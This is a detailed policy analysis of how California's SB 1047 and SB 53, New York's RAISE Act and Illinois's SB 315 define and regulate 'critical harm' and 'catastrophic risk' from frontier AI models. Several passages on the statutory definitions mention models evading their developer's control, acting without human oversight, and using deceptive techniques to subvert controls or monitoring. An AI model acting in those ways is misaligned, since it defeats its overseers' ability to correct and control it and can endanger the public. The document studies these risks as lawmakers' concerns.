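| 20 June | "reasonable assurance" | Producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Final text | "reasonable care" | The same |

Excluding a possibility is close to proving a negative, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. "Reasonable assurance" is less demanding, but it still concerns the result, because a developer must be confident that its precautions will work. The February text already used the phrase for the safety protocol, and by June the drafters had extended it to the exemption.

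"Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct. It is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and according to the Senate analysis, Californians were already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer that took sensible precautions could have met the standard even if its model later contributed to a disaster. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similar models. Leading developers would therefore have helped set the standard for each other.

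The final bill required developers to take care, and a separate clause prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had been careful. Biden's order contained no such ban.

### The $100 million test

The early bill covered some models below the compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have captured efficiently trained models, but the Senate Judiciary Committee found it unclear who would choose the benchmarks. By 5 June the drafters had replaced the performance test with a cost test. To be covered, a new model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average market prices. ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* reported that no model had reached that cost as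 of July and quoted Wiener telling a hearing, "This is not about smaller AI models."

At 2023 prices the compute and cost thresholds were nearly equivalent, but they would have diverged as computing became cheaper. If the price fell by half, a developer could train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, above the compute threshold, for about $75 million and have no duties under the bill. Inflation adjustments from 2026 would also have raised the cost threshold.

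From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that legislators might have to act if cheaper models proved dangerous. It also thought a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The cost test reassured small companies, but it had the opposite effect to the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to lower compute thresholds as algorithms improve.

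The bill had a separate threshold for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. In June it was 3 × 10^25 operations, and if a company used less, the original developer remained responsible for the resulting model. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee such a model's safety. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), about 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens at which fine-tuning could start to change the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

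### The August amendments and the final definition

Wiener amended the bill again in August in response to criticism from technology companies, though Fortune (2024) reported that he had not conceded every point. The new text adopted "reasonable care", abolished the Frontier Model Division, and gave most of the division's work to the Attorney General and an existing state agency. It also removed the threat of prosecution for perjury. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would become responsible for it only if the computing also cost more than $10 million. Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that cheaper fine-tuning remained the original developer's responsibility. The extra test would have made little difference at 2023 prices, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost roughly $30 million.

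The most important concession limited civil penalties. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) says that developers would face them only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A violation that killed or injured one person would have been enough, even if the harm fell short of a "critical harm." For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could still have ordered a developer to fix a serious danger before anyone was hurt.

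The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines critical harms as those "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". A derivative is, broadly, a copy or a modified version. The definition lists four harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone creates or uses "in a manner that results in mass casualties";
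- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if its conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human;
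- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The words "materially" and "precise instructions" exclude models that played only a minor part in the harm. The definition also excludes harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. This partly solves the problem that the Assembly committee identified in June. The bill never specified how many deaths count as "mass casualties", so developers could not have known the threshold.

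The amendments did not win over the main opponents. In a 15 August letter to Newsom, eight members of Congress objected to the bill's focus on hypothetical dangers, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. OpenAI argued that regulation was a job for the federal government and that companies would leave California. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Legislators gave the bill final approval on 29 August (CalMatters, 2024).

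### The veto and the replies

Newsom had not publicly taken a side during the debate, but had warned that overregulation could put California in a "perilous position". His veto message instead objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

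The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had already told the Senate in the spring that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it equated size with risk. The Senate analysis quotes Wiener's answer that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation without testing. On this view, the threshold determined which developers had to look for dangers, and "critical harm" described those dangers. The developer of a large but harmless model would have had to do some testing and paperwork but could have released it.

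That answers the complaint that the bill was too broad better than the complaint that it was too narrow. The bill would have imposed almost no duties on the developer of a dangerous model trained for $50 million. Newsom's criticism was stronger because the drafters had removed the performance test, which might have covered such a model, and set a minimum cost that regulators could not lower. However, if he was mainly worried about small models, he could have asked for a lower threshold, and many of the companies urging a veto wanted fewer rules.

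Newsom's point about use concerns a different group of risks. A small program that wrongly rejects loan applications can do serious harm in a sensitive setting, but it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The EU deals with harms like wrongful loan rejections through its "high-risk" rules and with extreme harms through "systemic risk". SB 1047 addressed only extreme harms, and Newsom did not explain why such a law had to cover both.

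Newsom still wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting to protect the public. He called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but wanted them based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the state's leaders had turned against the language of catastrophic risk, even though it pleased people who opposed regulation on economic grounds.

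Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from any American policymaker, and that voluntary promises were unenforceable. He considered it contradictory to criticise the bill for doing both too much and too little, and rejected the suggestion that it was not based on evidence. The Assembly had passed the bill with 48 votes, six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025.

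## California's SB 53 and "catastrophic risk"

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage "catastrophic risk", but it does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, based much of SB 53 on a report that Newsom requested the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

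### The working group's report

Newsom asked three people to advise him on governing generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The group took no position on any bill.

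The term "catastrophic risk" probably did not come from the group. The executive summary of its report warns of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms" and refers to "material risks", but does not contain the word "catastrophic".

Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already pose. A chatbot adds little marginal risk by repeating a library book's account of a poison, but it may add a lot by correcting a novice's laboratory mistakes. An Assembly committee removed a similar test from SB 1047 in June 2024.

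The group also sorted the risks by strength of evidence, following the International AI Safety Report. Scams, bias and privacy violations had already done clear harm. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses was growing but incomplete, and experts disagreed on whether such harms were months or decades away.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The group replied, in effect, that evidence includes more than harms people have already suffered, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also cited new evidence from AI companies, including OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

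Most of the group's advice was about producing more evidence. Under this approach, which it called "trust but verify," developers would publish information about their models and outsiders would be able to check it. In 2024, an index of 14 major developers gave them an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

The group described four types of threshold for deciding which developers a law covers, based on the developer's size, a model's cost or compute, the model's test results, or its number of users. It recommended choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose and making it possible to change both the measure and the numerical cutoff. A developer can estimate compute before training but has no test results until the model exists, so a threshold based on tests cannot easily trigger duties that apply before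 training.

### What the legislature took up

Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations. The law's findings repeat parts of the report almost word for word, including a sentence about "a robust and transparent evidence environment". They also name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks. The group had listed these three, along with job losses, as less certain dangers.

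The report lists "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments. The corresponding finding in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations, and the law does not require them.

| Working group's proposal | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Focus on marginal risk | Partly, through an exclusion for public information |
| Publish safety and security practices | Yes, for large frontier developers |
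| Disclose testing before release | Yes, in summary, for large frontier developers |
| Disclose data sources and effects after release | No |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | No |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report risks as well as illegal acts | Yes, for some employees |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Yes |
| Keep thresholds adaptable | Partly, through yearly recommendations to the legislature |

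The revenue and compute thresholds in SB 53 fit the group's advice reasonably well, though neither measures danger directly. The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties, and developers can calculate compute in advance.

### From "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) began on 7 January 2025 as a single sentence, which declared an intent to establish safeguards for "frontier models" and did not define any risk. The safeguards might include the working group's findings. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the first amendments to 27 February and the next to 27 March.

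The first defined term was "critical risk". It appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of the bill from early March, when it only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The drafters evidently worked from SB 1047. They kept "critical" but changed "harm" to "risk", and one clause still mentioned "critical harm from covered models", although the new bill defined neither "critical harm" nor "covered models".

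That version already used numbers where SB 1047 had said "mass casualties". It defined a critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities would cause death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its definition of a foundation model, which mentioned "broad data" and "self-supervision", resembled the one in Biden's revoked order. By July the drafters had replaced that definition with wording close to the European Parliament's.

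The 27 March version of SB 53 still used "critical risks", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By 8 July the term was "catastrophic risk", and the bill had grown into a transparency law that MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* presented as a successor to the vetoed SB 1047. The July text also introduced "critical safety incident" for events that developers must report. The drafters may have renamed the risk because two terms beginning with "critical" would have been easy to confuse.

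The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the new definition. The thresholds were still 100 people and $1 billion, but the harm now had to involve a "dangerous capability", which the bill defined separately. A model had one if it could do any of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
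- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- commit extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony with limited human intervention;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In early 2024, SB 1047 had similarly used both "hazardous capability" and "critical harm". In both bills, the drafters later moved the list of dangers into the main definition.

| | Early March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Enacted |
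|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding share values |
| Link to the harm | "will result in" | "materially contribute" | "materially contribute" |
| Number of events | No limit stated | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
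| List of dangers | In the definition | Under "dangerous capability" | In the definition |
| Developers covered | Computing cost of at least $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |

### The September amendments

The committee proposed strengthening the July bill by requiring yearly outside audits from 2030. It also proposed limiting the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening start-ups. Neither change lasted long in that form.

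The final amendments, of 5 September, were part of an effort to meet opponents' objections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, Wiener had narrowed the bill since its previous hearing by dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The duties, which in July had covered all of a large developer's foundation models, now covered only those above the compute threshold. The Attorney General also lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers, a power that still appeared in a California Legislature analysis of the 2 September text.

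The casualty threshold, however, fell from 100 people to 50, which widened the definition. The committee's long list of changes does not include this one.

Other changes to the definition offset much of that widening. Suppose a criminal gang asks a model to write malicious code, then runs the attack on a hospital network itself, killing 120 patients. The July text covered this because it included cyberattacks that a model assisted in and that killed more than 100 people. The enacted text probably does not, because it covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But the enacted text would cover an attack that a model planned and ran alone and that killed 60 patients, which the July text would not.

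The lower number also matters less for planning than it seems. A developer assessing a new model can hardly distinguish a danger to 60 people from a danger to 110, and a model that helps someone release a contagious virus threatens far more people than that. The number is likely to matter more after an accident, when officials can count the victims.

The Senate had passed the earlier, narrower bill by 37 votes to 0. On 13 September it accepted the Assembly's version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan.

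### The definition clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), enacted as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm. The harm must reach a scale set by the law and arise from a single incident of a kind the law lists.

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a foreseeable risk is one that a sensible developer could anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to matter to a decision. Neither word sets a probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people might well be material, while the same chance of killing 51 is harder to judge. SB 53 can use a looser test than the "unreasonable risk" of SB 1047 because it mainly requires developers to assess and describe the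 risk.

The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. "Storage" covers a company that keeps a finished model on poorly protected servers. "Use," which was not in the March text, covers a company that runs an unreleased model for its own research.

Under this definition, only a frontier model can create a catastrophic risk. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The legislature uses the term more loosely in its findings, where it warns that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need another law. This partly acknowledges Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored small models, but the new law does not cover them either.

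The enacted definition uses "materially contribute" where the March version used "will result in." A terrorist who uses a model also needs materials, equipment and a plan, so under the March wording a developer could have argued that the model alone would not result in deaths. Under the enacted wording, the model can be one of several causes, provided its contribution was significant.

The harm must involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A radioactive device that hurt nobody but contaminated a business district could therefore qualify. The law counts intangible property, but a separate section excludes a fall in the value of shares.

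The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across separate incidents. If unconnected poisoners each used the same model to kill one person, the total could pass 50 deaths without any single incident reaching that threshold. A coordinated series of attacks is harder to classify because the law does not define where one incident ends and another begins. The July text would have counted such a series as a "scheme, or course of conduct", and the deletion of those words suggests that the legislature wanted a narrower definition.

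The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

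Whether a model's help with weapons counts depends on the quality of that help, and it can count even if a person is in charge throughout. Cyberattacks and crimes count only if the model acts more or less alone. In July, the list of crimes included every serious or violent felony. The enacted list is shorter and leaves out arson, for example, which is a serious felony in California.

The clause on evading control doesn't require a crime or an intent to deceive. A model that kept operating machinery after its user had tried to stop it might qualify if enough people were hurt. California's definition describes this danger more plainly than the Bletchley Declaration does and, unlike the declaration, has legal consequences.

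### The exclusions

The first exclusion is for information that anyone can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is the closest the law comes to the working group's idea of marginal risk, but it is much narrower because it only compares a model's output with what is already public. The exclusion does not apply to damage done by an autonomous model, even if human hackers could have done the same damage.

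The wording also closes a loophole in SB 1047, which excluded information available from sources other than covered models. A developer could have pointed to a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer, but SB 53 requires a source that is not a foundation model. An AI system may still have supplied that public source, a problem an Assembly committee noticed in 2024.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to design a weapon, the developer would not have to treat that use as a catastrophic risk. The last exclusion, for harm from a model combined with other software, applies only where the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion mostly adds emphasis.

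### Comparison with "critical harm"

| | SB 1047: critical harm | SB 53: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the term describes | The harm | The risk of harm |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million, but not for weapons | More than $1 billion, for any listed danger |
| Weapons | Creation or use that causes mass casualties | Expert-level assistance in creation or release |
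| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | On any target, by the model without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes by a model | Limited human oversight; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | Not listed separately | Listed separately |
| Other dangers | Harms of comparable severity | None |
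| Main legal effect | Duty of care and a ban on some releases | Disclosure and reporting |

Each definition is broader in some respects. SB 53 has a clear and fairly low casualty figure, counts property damage from weapons, and lists evasion of control. SB 1047 had the lower financial threshold and covered more crimes, attacks directed by humans, and unforeseen dangers of similar gravity. SB 53 has no general clause for unforeseen dangers, which makes the term more predictable for developers but excludes any danger the legislature did not think of.

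The larger difference is that a mistake in defining "critical harm" could have kept a product off the market, whereas a mistake in defining "catastrophic risk" leads to too much or too little paperwork.

### Duties that use the term

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole law. "Catastrophic risk" appears in most of the main duties, and a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue counted with its affiliates, has all of them:

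- to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to review it every year;
- to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of the part that outside evaluators played;
- to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
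- to report critical safety incidents;
- to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- to protect employees who report certain dangers, and to give them an anonymous internal channel.

A frontier developer with less revenue does not need a framework, and its transparency reports cover only basic matters such as a model's languages and intended uses. It must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, and it may not punish whistleblowers.

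SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. After publishing the framework, the developer must follow it or face a civil penalty.

The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use. The enacted law keeps summaries of these assessments confidential, even though outsiders know least about unreleased models.

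SB 53 also preempts any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could still pass a rule on a different subject, such as the use of AI in hiring.

### "Critical safety incident"

A critical safety incident can be far smaller than a catastrophe. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
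- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two of these require only one injured person. The fourth requires no injury, but it depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, because deception counts only if it shows that such a risk has materially increased.

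Wiener narrowed this term heavily in September. Under the July version, any theft of a model's weights was an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Loss of control counted if it damaged property, and deception counted without proof of greater catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires a developer to report the theft of even its most powerful model only if the theft leads to death or injury. By then a report is of limited use for prevention, whereas officials might learn from a theft reported before anyone is injured. The working group had recommended starting with a "tightly defined set of harms" so that reports would be consistent. That supports a narrow definition, but it hardly justifies excluding thefts that have not yet hurt anyone.

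Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The office must not publish details of individual cases that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. From 2027, it will give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary.

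### A second definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" twice, in the Business and Professions Code for frameworks and reports, and in the Labor Code for whistleblowers. The definitions are nearly identical, except that the Labor Code uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company does not have to mention that model in its framework. SB 1047 had made a similar distinction.

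The protection is otherwise narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and no longer covers contractors. The employee must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk makes the company's work a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A model that might steal $2 billion from a bank would present a catastrophic risk, but perhaps not a danger to health or safety.

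San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* blames late bargaining with industry for these limits. It also claims that employees are protected only if a problem has already caused injury or death or could cause harm above the law's thresholds. But the law also protects covered employees who report a violation of its transparency rules, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone is in danger. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct.

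### Future changes to the definitions

The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. Both considerations build on the working group's advice on thresholds. The department can only advise, so any change needs a new statute.

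SB 53 calls for regular review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature expected the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds in those definitions to go out of date as the technology and the industry changed. It set no regular review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

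## The New York and Illinois laws

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, while California's legislators were still amending SB 53. The bill used the term "critical harm" from SB 1047 and, like SB 1047, barred developers from releasing models that were too dangerous. Nine months later, New York replaced the term with California's "catastrophic risk" and deleted the ban. Illinois adopted the same definition in July 2026 and also required outside audits.

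### "Critical harm" in the June 2025 bill

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The Senate approved it on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". SB 53 had almost the same figures at the time. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause the harm or materially enable it, in one of two ways:

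- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through an AI model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

The bill limited when developers could be blamed for harm caused by other people. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, for example, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the terrorist's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a better design or better security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer could have argued that terrorism is a foreseeable but improbable use of a chatbot.

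The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, the same two tests as in SB 1047. It also covered smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one or its output, if the computing for the small model cost more than $5 million. But the bill imposed duties only on companies that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so the distillation rule mainly affected large companies' own cheaper models. A newcomer that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties.

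NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. It argued that the bill would harm innovation and competitiveness without effectively improving public safety (quoted in Fitzgerald, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*).

### The chapter amendment

Hochul had several months to decide because the state constitution sets no deadline for legislators to send a bill to the governor. Once she has it, she must act within 10 days, or 30 if the legislature is out of session. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* pointed out that she could wait until New Year's Eve and negotiate changes in exchange for her signature.

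She did so through a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the one she signed. The name comes from New York's practice of making each bill that becomes law a chapter of that year's laws. The governor and legislators agree on the changes, the governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders then introduce the second one. Berman and Oberfield (2025) noted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has actively used this process as an alternative to vetoes.

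According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's law. She and Bores agreed on a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), still used the June bill's term, "safety and security protocols". The agreed changes would turn that document into a "frontier AI framework".

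For the next three months, the signed statute did not include the agreed changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* based its advice to companies on those changes rather than the signed text. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

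New York appears to have had a ban on dangerous releases in force for about a week in March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days too late to stop the original from taking effect. The ban probably had little practical importance, since both chambers had already voted to remove it.

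### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and its findings also repeat phrases from SB 53.

| | Critical harm, June 2025 | Catastrophic risk, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
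| Damage | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property, excluding share values |
| Number of events | No limit stated | One incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release |
| Acts by a model alone | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
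| Evading control | Only as something to test for | Listed separately |
| Misuse by other people | Must be a probable consequence of the developer's activities | No separate test |
| Public information | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some distilled models | Foundation models above 10^26 operations |

The new definition is broader in some ways. It has a lower casualty threshold and no longer requires another person's misuse to be a probable result of the developer's work, so it is harder for a developer to argue that terrorism falls outside it. It also lists evasion of control as a separate danger. Some duties now apply to every developer of a frontier model, whereas the June bill covered only those that had spent more than $100 million.

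The law is narrower than the June text in other ways. Under the June text, deaths from several separate incidents could have been added together. That text also covered reckless killing, which is manslaughter in New York, a crime the new definition does not name. The law also drops the distillation rule, so it covers a small model with most of a frontier model's abilities only if the small model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

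### The end of the ban

The most significant cut was a sentence in the June bill that barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Another clause required "appropriate safeguards" to prevent such a risk. The bill defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only internally.

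The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill let the attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". That overstates the power, because the attorney general could only sue and a court would have decided the case. But a developer would have had to release its model without knowing which risks a court would consider unreasonable.

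The amended law contains no such ban. As in California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework not to release any model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, New York can penalise it for releasing one. The company can revise the promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York also dropped a requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers now publish summaries of their assessments and results.

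### What New York kept and added

The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is unchanged from the June bill and is shorter than California's, which is 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The faster deadline applies to far fewer events than legislators first intended. In the June text, a "safety incident" included the theft of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. The amended law uses California's definition, under which a theft is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

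Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office also runs a registration scheme, which SB 53 lacks. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the only ban left in the act. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts and main owners, which for a private company means anyone with at least 5%. Developers must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed.

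The office can write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring more information, such as follow-up reports after an incident or copies of developers' frameworks. The act sets no deadline for these rules. By contrast, California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law. The New York office's rulemaking power does not expressly cover the definition of catastrophic risk, but the office can suggest amendments in its yearly reports, which begin in January 2028.

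### Illinois's SB 315

An Illinois senator introduced SB 315 in January 2025 as a bill that would have made technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026, senators replaced the entire text with an AI law, a common way to save time late in a session.

The Senate passed the new text on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* reported the vote as 52 to 5, and Mondaq described the House vote as unanimous. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* gives 27 May as the date the legislature finished, while Digital Policy Alert gives 29 May.

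Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. He complained that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, compared the bill to the safeguards governments built around cars, electricity and air travel.

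The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches New York's amended one word for word, including the three exclusions, except that it writes the figures as numerals. The statute requires both a listed kind of incident and harm on the stated scale. Some summaries make this unclear. The Mondaq article, for example, lists expert help with weapons, unsupervised conduct and evading control as alternatives to the casualty and damage figures. On that reading, any model that evaded its developer's control would be a catastrophic risk.

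Illinois also copied New York's registration rules, including a drafting error, but shortened the renewal period to one year. Both laws penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but neither defines that phrase, which presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 has no findings. It uses "catastrophic risk" only in the definition of the term and in provisions with legal effect.

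The Illinois law differs from California's in several smaller ways:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.
- Whistleblowers can report catastrophic risks only from frontier models, while California's Labor Code also covers a frontier developer's smaller models.
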